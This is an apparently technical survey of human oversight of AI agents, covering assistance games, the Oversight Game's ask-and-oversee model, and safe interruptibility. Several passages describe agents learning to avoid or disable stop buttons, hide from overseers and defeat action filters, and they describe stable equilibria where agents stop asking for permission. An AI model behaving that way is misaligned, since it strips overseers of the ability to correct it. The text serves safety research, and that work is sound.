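Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person and an assistant build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and only the person sees the plan. Correctly placing or removing a block adds 1 to the reward, and doing so incorrectly subtracts 1.

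Laidlaw and colleagues fix a model of the person and train the assistant to respond to it as well as possible, rather than computing an optimal pair of policies. Fixing the model turns the game into a POMDP for the assistant alone. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, largely failed at this. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even with the best variant of PPO, the assistant contributed only about 7 per cent of the house.

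AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. One neural network produces four outputs: a probability for each type of block at each position in the plan, a prediction of the person's next action, a policy for the assistant, and an estimate of future reward. A search algorithm uses the first two to simulate the possible results of each action the assistant could take. With the same simulated person, the assistant now built 27 per cent of the house, and the person's placements and removals fell from 200 to 158.

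Human models that simply maximised reward built faster than real people and predicted their actions poorly. For the final assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues used a human model that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people. Sixteen participants then each built one house five times. After a practice build, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper, in varying order. Participants placed or removed significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. When a participant removed one wrong block, AssistanceZero often removed similar ones.

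In the formal model behind AssistanceZero, the person's action depends only on the state and the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues cite the 2016 paper for the claim that an optimal person needs nothing more, but the result in that paper also includes the assistant's belief. A person who ignores that belief cannot adapt her teaching to it. Their human model does have a memory, though, and may reproduce some teaching from the recordings. The formal model also requires that the person know her goal, and the study met this requirement by showing her the plan as a transparent overlay in the game. People who ask for help with an essay or a program may not have such a complete plan in mind.

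### Several assistants

Suppose n assistants serve the same person. If they all see the state and every action, they hold the same belief about θ. The coordinator can then treat their joint action as one action from a larger set, so the reduction still works.

When assistants have private observations, the hidden state can no longer be limited to s and θ. It must also include each assistant's history of observations, because the coordinator sees only what everyone sees. With two possible observations per step, one assistant has 1,024 possible histories after ten steps, and three assistants have more than a billion combinations. The coordinator must also give each assistant a rule that assigns an action to every history, and with two actions there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such rules. Malik and colleagues' update does not solve this, because it removes only the person's rules from the search. It also requires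 her to predict how each assistant will respond, which she can't do reliably without knowing what each one has observed.

A variant of the matching game shows why an assistant's beliefs about the goal are no longer enough to determine what it should do. The person wants two assistants to choose θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The team earns 1 if both choose θ, nothing if both choose the other number, and −3 if they differ. The person signals θ, but each assistant independently misses the signal 30 per cent of the time. If both follow the signal when they see it and otherwise choose 0, they earn 0.115 on average. If both always choose 0, they average 0.5, which is the most they can achieve. An assistant that has seen the signal for 1 therefore knows the goal but should still choose 0, because its partner may have missed the signal. Following the signal earns more than always choosing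 0 only if each assistant sees it more than six times in seven.

In general, an assistance game with several assistants is as hard as any Dec-POMDP. If the person has only one possible goal and one possible action, she has no effect on the outcome, and what remains is a team of assistants with private observations. Any Dec-POMDP can be written in this form.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) shows how hard it is to decide whether any joint policy for a given Dec-POMDP earns an expected total reward of at least K over a horizon T. For any fixed number of agents, two or more, and with T smaller than the number of states, this problem is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. Under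 the same restrictions, the problem is P-complete for a Markov decision process, so it can be solved in polynomial time, and PSPACE-complete for a POMDP. The result first appeared in a 2000 conference paper, and most later work cites the 2002 journal version.

The proof uses a game in which two agents are questioned separately about how to tile an n × n grid. Every square needs a tile, and rules determine which tiles may be neighbours. The environment shows each agent one random square, and each agent names a tile for it without knowing which square the other has seen. If the squares are the same, the tiles must match, and if they are adjacent, the tiles must follow the neighbour rules. The agents can be sure of never losing only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid. For a 1,024 × 1,024 grid, the environment describes the two positions in 40 steps, but the agents need an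 answer for more than a million squares.

Therefore, no algorithm can solve every finite-horizon Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. This is proven, while it is only very likely that the worst cases take doubly exponential time. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) reports a proof that even finding a near-optimal policy is, in general, in the same complexity class as finding an optimal one. It also shows that adding communication leaves the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class of problem it considers, including those where messages have a cost. With no fixed horizon, the exact problem is undecidable, but *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives a method that comes within any chosen distance of the optimum in finite time.

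Some teams are easier to plan for than the worst-case result suggests. If each agent affects and observes only its own part of the world, and the reward is the sum of separate rewards, the problem splits into independent Markov decision processes. Goldman and Zilberstein give polynomial-time algorithms for some less trivial cases in which the agents work towards specified goal states. It can also be possible to learn a useful policy for a particular task, as AssistanceZero did for a POMDP far too large to solve exactly. However, AssistanceZero was a single assistant, and the experiments of Malik and colleagues and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also used single assistants. None of this work includes a comparable result for several assistants with private observations.

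A well-informed person does not necessarily make the problem easier. Bernstein and colleagues add a third agent that sees the full state but has only one available action, and the problem remains NEXP-complete. A person who sees everything but cannot act or signal is like this third agent, so she can help only if she can convey what she knows to the assistants.

### Several people with different goals

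An assistant that serves several people may be unable to satisfy them all. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) considers N people, called principals, each with a private reward function Rᵢ. Each person gives one demonstration, and a single assistant then tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. Because each person cares only about her own reward, this is no longer a team game, and she may gain by misrepresenting what she wants.

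Suppose an assistant sets a thermostat to the average of the temperatures two people demonstrate. One wants 18 degrees and the other wants 22, so honest demonstrations produce 20. If the second person demonstrates 26 instead, the average is 22, which is what she wants. Fickinger and colleagues show that the same manipulation works on a common form of inverse reinforcement learning, which matches the average features of all the demonstrations. A person can calculate her best misleading demonstration in polynomial time, so computational difficulty does not prevent the manipulation.

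Combining the demonstrations differently would not remove the problem. A procedure is "straightforward" if each person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Allan Gibbard proved that a deterministic procedure can be straightforward only if it has just two possible outcomes or lets one person decide. A straightforward procedure that uses chance must be a random mix of procedures that each either have two possible outcomes or let one person choose among a set of lotteries.

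Fickinger and colleagues respond with a condition they call collegiality, which requires people to earn a large enough share of their reward through their own work. Let β be the weight a person gives to the results of her demonstration relative to the results of the assistant's actions. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, a misleading demonstration loses her at least β and gains her at most M, so she never benefits from lying when β > M. In the thermostat example, she would have to spend so long at 26 degrees that lying left her worse off. The published bound defines M as the largest reward for a single step. If the assistant acts for T steps, a lie could gain her as much as T × M, and β would have to exceed that.

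Smaller values of β also help. With three voters, three options and plurality voting, a voter has a reason to lie under a third of possible preferences when β is 0, but under only a ninth when β is 1. Full honesty may require a much larger value. In a simulated grid world, the strategic person became honest only when β exceeded 100. Collegiality is least likely to hold when the assistant does far more work than the person, which is also when assistants are most useful. In the office-supplies example, the person makes two items and the assistant makes up to 100.

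Even honest demonstrations may not reveal the best compromise. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would choose it for herself. An earlier workshop paper, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), proposes letting people choose repeatedly and rewarding each choice only the first time a person makes it. People who prefer earlier rewards then work down from their favourite option to their least favourite, which reveals their rankings. In the later paper's version of the algorithm, the assistant picks among all options with equal probability half the time, and otherwise picks at random with higher probabilities for highly ranked options. With m options, the best possible total is at most on the order of √(m log m) times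 this method's expected total. The proof covers one assistant and a situation that never changes.

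## The human as a supervisor who is asked for permission

In an assistance game, the agent learns what the person wants. A supervisor may instead face a system that has finished learning and whose goals she can't change or even describe. She wants to check its risky actions without checking every action. Overman and Bayati model this situation in *The Oversight Game* by adding a permission layer to the trained system, where an agent learns when to ask for permission and a person learns when to step in.

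### The rules of the game

The model starts from a Markov decision process and a base policy, σ, which proposes an action σ(s) in every state s and stays fixed throughout. At each step, the agent's choice to play or ask and the person's simultaneous choice to trust or oversee determine what the system executes:

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | σ(s) | σ(s) |
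| **Agent asks** | σ(s) | Over(s, σ(s)) |

Over(s, σ(s)) is the result of the person's check. She may approve the proposal, substitute another action or switch the system off. Switching off leads to an extra state, s_off, which the system never leaves and in which both players receive 0. Any other executed action changes the state as it would in the original process. The model reduces to the older off-switch game if the game lasts one step, the person always oversees, and she can only approve or switch off.

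The supervisor and the agent choose simultaneously because the supervisor cannot watch every decision as it happens. In effect, she decides whether to pay attention before she knows whether a request is coming. The agent would be of little use if it waited for permission at every step.

Overman and Bayati mostly give both players the same reward:

R = −λ · [executed action is unsafe] − c_ask · [agent asks] − c_over · [person oversees]

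Each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. To write down this reward, the designers need a list of the unsafe actions in each state, a penalty λ, and a cost for each kind of effort. They don't need to know the reward used to train σ, which may be inaccessible or too complex to understand. The cost c_over applies whenever the person chooses to oversee, even if the agent plays and her attention has no effect.

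The lay summary of *The Oversight Game*, a 2026 ICML poster, gives a practical reason for limiting requests: people who are asked too often stop giving useful answers. The model represents this burden only as a penalty, so the person's checks don't get worse as requests accumulate.

### Markov potential games

The main theorem applies to Markov potential games, a class that Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, defined for any number of players. A Markov game belongs to this class if, for every starting state, there is a single function Φ of the joint policy such that

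Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

for every player i and any two of its policies, πᵢ and πᵢ′. Here Vᵢ is player i's expected return, and π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of all the other players. When one player alone changes its policy, the potential Φ therefore changes by exactly what that player gains or loses. Every team game qualifies, with the shared return as Φ.

It follows that each player's value splits into two parts:

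Vᵢ(π) = Φ(π) + Uᵢ(π₋ᵢ)

All players share Φ. The dummy term Uᵢ can differ between players, but player i cannot influence it because it depends only on what the others do.

Potential games also give independent learners a guarantee that independent Q-learning lacks. Suppose each player uses policy gradient, which shifts its action probabilities in the direction that raises its own return. Every player's gradient is also a gradient of Φ, so the players are jointly doing gradient ascent on Φ. Leonardos and colleagues prove that they reach a joint policy from which no player can gain more than ε by changing its own policy alone. The number of updates grows in proportion to 1/ε² if the players know their gradients exactly and 1/ε⁶ if they estimate them from samples. However, the players may stop at any of the game's equilibria, and some can be much worse than others.

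When the players' rewards differ, it can be hard to tell whether a game is a Markov potential game. Leonardos and colleagues give an example with two states. In state 0 the first player receives 2 and the second receives nothing, whatever they do, and in state 1 the rewards are reversed. On its own, each state is trivially a potential game, since the players' choices don't affect the current reward. But their choices determine the next state. The game stays where it is if they choose the same number and moves to the other state if they choose different numbers. In state 0 the first player therefore wants to match and the second wants to mismatch, so no pair of deterministic policies is an equilibrium. Every Markov potential game has a deterministic equilibrium, so this game is not a Markov potential game.

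A Markov game is a Markov potential game if every state taken separately is a potential game and the players' actions do not affect the transitions between states. Oversight games generally do not meet the second condition, because the overseer's actions are meant to change what happens next.

### The local alignment theorem

Overman and Bayati ask whether an agent that gains by acting without permission can harm the person by doing so. They hold the person's policy π_H fixed and compare two policies for the agent that differ only in one state s, where one plays and the other asks. Let V₁ and V_H be the values of the agent and the person, and let Δ denote the change in a quantity, starting from s, when the agent switches from the policy that asks to the policy that plays.

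The theorem needs two premises. The game must be a Markov potential game, and it must satisfy the ask-burden assumption:

ΔU_H ≥ 0

This means that any benefit the person gets from being asked comes through the potential. This would not hold for someone who enjoyed the requests for their own sake.

The proof begins with the agent. Its dummy term depends only on π_H, which is the same in both cases, so the term cancels:

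ΔV₁ = ΔΦ

If the agent gains by playing, the potential therefore rises by the same amount. The person's dummy term depends on the agent's policy, so it does not cancel:

ΔV_H = ΔΦ + ΔU_H

The first term on the right is at least zero because the agent gained, and the second is at least zero by the ask-burden assumption, so the person's value cannot fall. The same holds for a series of switches from asking to playing, as long as each one benefits the agent and the person's policy does not change.

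The guarantee does not cover an agent that switches to asking. Suppose the person always oversees, a request itself lowers her payoff by 2 and does not affect the agent's, and her check prevents a loss of 1 for each of them. Asking then raises the agent's payoff by 1 and lowers hers by 1. Both premises hold in this example, so the theorem does not rule out an agent that asks too much.

With a shared reward, the two players' values are identical and the theorem is true by definition. It adds something only when the rewards differ, and it is hard to find such cases that meet the premises. Overman and Bayati offer one they call strict shutdown. Overseeing always switches the system off, and only the person pays the cost c of a request. Letting the proposal go ahead is worth W_H to her and W₁ to the agent, with W_H at least as large as W₁. If she oversees with probability q, they find that

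ΔU_H = q(W_H − W₁) + c

This is never negative, so the ask-burden assumption appears to hold. However, the derivation assumes that the game is a Markov potential game, and the formula gives reason to doubt this. By definition, U_H cannot depend on the person's own policy, yet q is part of her policy. In a one-step game, the contradiction disappears only if W_H equals W₁. The example is then far narrower than it first seems, because it covers only two players who value the outcome equally and differ only in how much a request burdens them.

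### Safety with as little oversight as possible

A further theorem concerns the shared reward. The joint policy with the highest possible return never executes an unsafe action, and among all safe joint policies it has the lowest expected cost of asking and overseeing. This requires that overseeing can always produce a safe result and that the penalty is large enough:

λ > (c_ask + c_over) / (1 − γ)

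The right-hand side is the cost of asking and overseeing at every step forever. When the penalty for a violation exceeds this cost, a joint policy about to commit one could get a higher return by switching to constant supervision. In a gridworld experiment by Overman and Bayati, the costs were 0.1 for asking and 0.05 for overseeing, with γ = 0.99, so the threshold was 15, well below the penalty of 50.

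The threshold is higher if unsafe joint policies lead to violations only some of the time. The appendix assumes that every unsafe joint policy leads to a violation with probability at least η, and it divides the threshold by η. With η = 0.1, the penalty would have to exceed 150. Assuming a minimum probability suits deterministic policies better than random ones. An agent that meets a risky state once and plays there with probability one in a million is unsafe, but its chance of a violation is smaller than any useful η.

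The shared reward gives no credit for completing the original task. To bound the loss on that task, Overman and Bayati assume that each correction lowers its value by at most ε compared with following σ. The total loss is then at most ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε when γ is 0.99. This bound excludes cases where the system switches off. The exclusion matters because every reward in the game is zero or negative, and all rewards after a shutdown are zero. If the human oversees by switching the system off, an early shutdown can therefore have the highest total reward of any safe policy, even though it abandons the task.

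### A safe equilibrium and an unsafe one

Neither theorem determines which equilibrium two learning players will reach. The following one-step calculation, which does not come from *The Oversight Game*, shows why this matters. The penalty is 50, asking and overseeing cost 0.1 each, and σ proposes an unsafe action with probability 0.1. The players must choose before they know whether the proposal is unsafe. An overseen action is always safe. Without effective oversight, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 50 = 5, so the shared reward is:

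| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | −5.0 | −5.1 |
| **Agent asks** | −5.1 | −0.2 |

This game resembles the matching game, except that one way of matching is far better than the other. Neither player can do better by changing alone when the agent asks and the person oversees, or when the agent plays and the person trusts. In the second case, an agent that starts asking loses 0.1 without changing the outcome, as does a person who starts overseeing. This unsafe equilibrium is therefore stable, although both players would gain 4.8 by changing together.

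Let q be the probability that the person oversees. The agent's expected payoff is −5.1 + 4.9q if it asks and −5 − 0.1q if it plays, so it gains by asking only if q exceeds 0.02. In general, the threshold is c_ask divided by the expected penalty, here 0.1/5. Because the two costs are equal, the person likewise gains by overseeing only if the agent asks more than 2 per cent of the time.

The local alignment theorem permits this result. If the person trusts, an agent that switches from asking to playing raises the shared reward from −5.1 to −5. The person benefits, as the theorem guarantees, but only by 0.1, whereas better coordination would gain 4.8. The theorem holds her policy fixed, so it does not cover what would happen if she started to oversee. The minimum-oversight theorem identifies ask and oversee as the best pair, but it does not show that learning leads there. The convergence result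 of Leonardos and colleagues guarantees only that the players approach some equilibrium.

With these numbers, players who both take small steps of equal size up the gradient reach the safe equilibrium unless their initial rates of asking and overseeing add up to less than 4 per cent. Rates that low are unlikely for players who start at random, but more plausible in a system that has run for months without an incident, where the operator has stopped checking and the agent has stopped asking. The more that asking and overseeing reduce the payoff, the wider the range of starting rates that lead to the unsafe equilibrium. If each reduces the payoff by 1, the 2 per cent threshold becomes 20 per cent.

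The order of moves also matters. If the person could wait for a request before deciding, she would compare −0.2 with −5.1 and oversee, and an agent that expected this would ask. Even with simultaneous moves, it would help to penalize her for overseeing only when the agent asks. She would then lose nothing by choosing to oversee, although she would also gain nothing while the agent never asked.

### When the agent knows more than the supervisor

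In the Oversight Game, both players see the full state. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives each player private information. The agent knows how good its proposal is, and the person knows how much she values each outcome. The players still share one reward, and overseeing incurs a penalty only if the agent asks.

In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item quickly from a top shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the movement will probably bring down the stack. The operator can't see this. She knows only that such proposals are hazardous 30 per cent of the time. To her, a safe retrieval is worth 430 on average and a hazardous one −840, so the average proposal is worth

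0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

Since this is more than the 0 she would get from stopping the robot, she trusts it. Overseeing carries no penalty in this example, but she would still trust the robot unless she put the probability of a hazard above about 34 per cent. A request carries a penalty of 100, and the robot expects her to trust it anyway, so it goes ahead with the hazardous retrieval without asking.

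Both players would do better if they agreed that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator could then treat a request as proof of danger and stop the robot. This would replace a loss of 840 with a loss of 100 from making the request. Tong calculates that the agreement is worth 96 per proposal, averaged over safe and hazardous proposals and allowing for an even chance that the operator has other preferences.

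In the one-step calculation above, a request was useless because the person was not paying attention, whereas here it is useless because the operator attaches no meaning to it. Tong shows two ways repeated play can make requests useful. The operator may learn about the robot's proposals from their outcomes, or the robot may ask even though the request will not help immediately, so that she is better informed in the next round. She decides whether to oversee before she sees the request, so her response comes one round late and the current retrieval still goes ahead.

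### Experiments with simulated supervisors

Overman and Bayati tested the shared reward in gridworlds, where a simulated agent moves between squares on a map. They first trained a base policy to reach a goal, then froze it and added hazards on its usual route. Overseeing meant replacing the proposed move with a random safe one, to represent a supervisor who recognises danger but does not know the best way around it. The agent and the simulated person then learned independently by policy gradient.

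At the start, the agent asked for permission about half the time, and the human oversaw it about half the time. During training, violations fell from about 15 per cent to zero, and the rate of intervention fell to 28.2 per cent. In one of the gridworlds, a four-room maze of 15 × 15 squares, a quarter of the open squares became forbidden. Both players remained cautious for about the first 3,500 of the 10,000 training iterations. Then, in the safe areas, the agent began to act without asking and the human began to trust it. The system still reached its goal but took longer than the unsafe base policy, because random moves often led away from the goal and the players were not rewarded for reaching it.

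The main experiment used tasks in which an AI assistant operates software tools. Overman and Bayati took 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a collection of tests for such assistants, and had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, turn each into a small Markov decision process. On average, a scenario had about ten states, two of them risky. The researchers trained on 114 scenarios and tested on the other 30.

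In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock, but does not specify which emails count as invitations or when access should end. If the assistant guesses the guest list, it admits the wrong people with probability 0.8, for a penalty of 40. If it guesses the end time, it leaves access open too long with probability 0.75, for the same penalty. Completing the task earns 30, and asking and overseeing each subtract 3. An assistant that never asks averages −32, and one that asks at every step averages about −18. Asking only at the two risky steps is best. Overman and Bayati put its average reward at 21, but they subtract 6 for interaction when two supervised steps should subtract 12. With all deductions and the 30 per cent chance that the first check halts the task included, the average is between 10.5 and 12.6, which is still well above the other two.

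A language model played the human in these tasks. Both players were copies of Qwen3-30B, each with its own small set of trainable weights, and each answered every prompt with a single word. In the ten runs the paper reports as successful, the trained agent asked in 99.4 per cent of risky states and 3.9 per cent of safe ones. The simulated supervisor oversaw in 99.8 per cent of risky states and 2.7 per cent of safe ones. Performance in safe states varied more between runs, and in one run the agent asked in 19.3 per cent of them. The average reward on the held-out scenarios rose from about −20 to 8.4.

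These results show that two separately trained models can learn to coordinate without exchanging messages. They are weaker evidence about human supervision. The simulated supervisor received the same description of every state as the agent, and its answers did not get worse with repetition. It was instructed to oversee risky actions, and the agent was instructed to ask about them. Every effective check led to a safe result. No person took part, so the experiments do not show whether real supervisors would learn the same division of labour or how often they would miss a danger.

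The experiments also started far from the unsafe equilibrium. At risky steps in the tool-use tasks, the agent initially asked, and the supervisor oversaw, about 85 per cent of the time. When the assistant must set an end time for the smart lock, the expected penalty is 30 and asking lowers the agent's payoff by 3, so the agent gains by asking if the supervisor oversees more than roughly 10 per cent of the time. In the maze, the threshold for a move into a forbidden square is about 0.2 per cent, and both players began near 50 per cent. These starting rates therefore strongly favoured learning to ask and oversee. A test of the unsafe equilibrium would have to start with an agent that almost never asks and a supervisor who almost never oversees.

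### Unequal rewards

Real supervisors and systems are unlikely to have exactly the same reward, so Overman and Bayati weaken that requirement in two ways. The simpler result assumes that, for any policy of the agent, the two players' values differ by at most δ. If the agent gains more than 2δ by playing instead of asking, the person must gain too, because her value for each option is within δ of the agent's and her gain is therefore at most 2δ smaller. Smaller gains for the agent don't guarantee that the person gains.

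The other result lets each player's reward differ from a common reward by up to κ at every step. If the agent gains by switching from asking to playing, the person can lose at most

4κ / (1 − γ)

This bound does not require the ask-burden assumption, but it can be too loose to be useful. Overman and Bayati tested a gridworld in which asking carried a penalty of 0.05 for the agent alone, and overseeing carried a penalty of 0.5 for the person alone. With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the person's loss could be as high as 200 under the bound, equal to four immediate violations at a penalty of 50 each. In the experiment, the simulated players avoided every hazard, with the agent asking at about 40 per cent of steps and the person overseeing at about 32 per cent. The bound alone would not have predicted this result.

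### From one agent to several

All these theorems and experiments involve one agent and one supervisor. Overman and Bayati point out that Markov potential games can have any number of players, and they conjecture that the alignment guarantee would hold for many agents if all the agents and people were players in such a game. They leave the formal extension to future work.

The algebra of the local alignment theorem would still work with several agents. If agent i gains by switching from asking to playing, the potential rises by the same amount, and the ask-burden assumption again ensures that the person is not harmed. Other agents could still lose, because agent j's dummy term depends on agent i's policy and may fall by more than the potential rises. It would also be harder to show that the game has a potential, because each additional agent with its own reward adds conditions that the same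 function Φ must meet.

A shared reward would guarantee a potential function but would not remove the unsafe equilibria. Suppose ten agents each face the one-step problem above on a separate task, their rewards add up, and the person chooses separately for each agent whether to trust or oversee. Each task has two stable pairs of actions, so the group has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 stable combinations. Only one of them is safe on every task, even if we generously assume that the person can handle all ten requests at once.

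## The human as an operator who interrupts agents while they learn

An operator with a stop button can override an agent without waiting for it to ask, unlike a supervisor who relies on the agent's requests. But the agent may still be learning when the operator interrupts it. If interruptions reduce its reward, it may learn to avoid the situations in which she presses the button, or to disable the button.

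### Safe interruptibility for one agent

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes inside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. Leaving aside the time a trip takes, the average reward for going outside falls to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay in and sort. The designers wanted it to fetch boxes, but it learns from the interruptions as if they were part of the task.

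To keep them out of the task, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy. Their interruption scheme, ⟨I, θ, π_INT⟩, consists of a trigger, a probability and a fallback policy. The trigger I(s) indicates whether to interrupt in state s, θₜ is the probability that the agent obeys at time t, and π_INT chooses its actions when it does. If π is the usual policy, the agent executes

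INT(π)(a | s) = θₜ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θₜ I(s)) π(a | s)

The agent is safely interruptible if, for every trigger and fallback policy, π still becomes optimal in the limit under some sequence θₜ that rises to 1. "Optimal" here means optimal assuming no further interruptions. A safely interruptible robot would keep fetching boxes no matter how often it rained.

Q-learning has this property because its update uses max Q(s′, a′), the value of the best next action, even if the agent then takes a different one. An interruption affects which entry the agent updates, but not the value that entry moves towards. The estimates still converge, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

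Constant interruptions could prevent this exploration. Orseau and Armstrong prove that the agent still explores enough if, on the k-th visit to a state, it explores with probability c/√k and ignores an interruption with probability c′/√k, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. The agent then takes each action with a probability of at least cc′/k divided by the number of actions. Since the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, the agent tries each action infinitely often. The theorem also requires a finite number of states that are all reachable from one another, bounded rewards and suitable learning rates.

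SARSA, another standard method, fails the definition. Its update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next. During an interruption a′ comes from the fallback policy, so the estimates include the cost of being interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong show the consequence with two states and γ = 0.5. In state 1 the agent can stay and earn 0.9, or move to state 2 and earn 1. In state 2 it can earn 1 again, but an interruption there forces an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, always taking the action that earns 1 is worth 2. If θ is at least 0.5, that plan is worth at most 1.75, while staying in state 1 forever is worth 1.8. SARSA therefore learns to stay where nobody interrupts it. The remedy is small: the update can use an action drawn from the agent's usual policy in place of the one it executed.

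In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extend the result for Q-learning to any rule that changes an agent's actions, including rules that inspect its policy. A Q-learning agent still learns as if its chosen actions took effect unchanged. Methods that search for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, account for the changes. Agents trained with these methods have an incentive to hide from the overseer or to make their policies look harmless to her. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a filter on its actions.

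According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), policy gradient is also not safely interruptible as it stands. The simulated players in the Oversight Game learned by this method. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods could easily be made safely interruptible.

Ignoring interruptions has drawbacks. An agent that expects no interruptions will not make sure to finish a delicate job before a shutdown scheduled for 2 a.m. Orseau and Armstrong think this case may need a completely different solution. Langlois and Everitt add that an agent that ignores all changes to its actions will not learn to avoid damaging its own motors either.

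### Two cars on a narrow road

With several agents, one agent can learn from interruptions to another. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Each car gets a reward for speed and a penalty for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he does not brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision.

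Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, because the gain in speed outweighs the small penalty. Adam still has full control of his own car, but he is now afraid to brake, and he cannot slow down safely if it snows.

Bob never interrupts his own car, so a guarantee about how it responds to its own interruptions doesn't help. Adam's braking is part of the environment for Bob's car. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that a malicious Adam could use the same mechanism to teach Bob's car dangerous habits. The example is a thought experiment that their paper does not simulate.

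### A definition that does not need an optimum

The 2016 definition compares what an agent learns with the optimal policy, but in a Markov game an agent has no optimal policy until the other agents' policies are fixed. The definition cannot simply use a Nash equilibrium instead, because common learning methods may never reach one.

El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore compare single learning steps. Under their definition, dynamic safe interruptibility, two conditions must hold for any triggers and fallback policies. The first is that interruptions leave room for exploration. There must be a sequence θₜ → 1 such that, for every state s, joint action a and time T,

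sₜ = s and aₜ = a for some t > T

The other condition is that interruptions do not change what an agent learns from a given experience. If Qᵢ is agent i's table before an update and Qᵢ′ its table afterwards, then

P(Qᵢ′ = q | Q₁, …, Qₙ, s, a, θ) = P(Qᵢ′ = q | Q₁, …, Qₙ, s, a)

Here a is the action the table records, which is the joint action for a joint action learner and the agent's own action for an independent learner. Given the tables, the state and this action, the probability of any new table must not depend on θ.

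The definition is weaker than its name suggests, because interruptions can still make some experiences more common than others. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that this may push a team towards one of several equilibria. An operator who keeps holding both agents at 0 in the matching game may well establish 0 as their convention. A reviewer of their paper asked whether either definition of safe interruptibility implies the other. The dynamic definition does not imply the other one, because agents that explore but never change their tables satisfy both of its conditions, although they learn nothing and so never become optimal.

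### Joint action learners

The positive result for joint action learners depends on a neutral learning rule. A rule is neutral if its update formula does not contain θ and nothing else in the recorded experience depends on θ once the state, the joint action and the current tables are given. Q-learning is neutral, but SARSA is not, because its record includes a next action that may come from the fallback policy.

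El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that joint action learners with a neutral rule and enough exploration satisfy both conditions. The reward and the next state depend on what all the agents did, whether they chose their actions or an operator forced them. A joint action learner sees the whole joint action, so it links the result to the actions that were actually taken. In the matching game, agent a learns that it earns nothing when it plays 0 and b plays 1, whether b or an operator chose b's action.

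This protects the tables but not necessarily the choices agents make with them. Claus and Boutilier's joint action learners weight their estimates by beliefs about what the partner will do. If an operator keeps forcing b to choose 1, a's table remains correct, but a comes to expect 1 and chooses 1 itself. El Mhamdi and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest extending the second condition to everything an agent's policy depends on. In a team game with a single equilibrium, agents can avoid such beliefs by each playing its part in the best joint action, but the matching game has more than one equilibrium.

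### Independent learners in the matching game

An independent learner records only its own action, and the matching game shows why this breaks the guarantee. In the counterexample of El Mhamdi and colleagues, the operators try to interrupt both agents at every step. The fallback policy has a play 0 and b play 1, and each agent obeys with probability θ. When b is not interrupted, it explores with probability ε, choosing 0 or 1 at random, and otherwise takes the action it rates more highly, currently 1.

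Suppose a chooses 0. It earns a reward only if b also chooses 0, and for that b must escape interruption, explore, and happen to pick 0:

P(reward) = (1 − θ) × ε × ½ = (ε/2)(1 − θ)

With ε = 0.2, the probabilities are as follows:

| θ | a's chance of reward from 0 | a's chance of reward from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The state, the tables and a's own action are the same in every row, yet the probability that a raises its estimate for 0 depends on θ. This violates the second condition, even though Q-learning is a neutral rule.

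In this case the interruptions only strengthen a preference for 1 that agent a would have learned anyway, but interruptions can also reverse a preference. If agent b prefers 0 and the operator forces it to 1, agent a earns a reward for choosing 0 with probability 0.9(1 − θ). Without interruptions this probability is 0.9, so agent a should choose 0. At θ = 0.5 it falls to 0.45, and agent a learns to choose 1 instead.

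### Discarding interrupted steps

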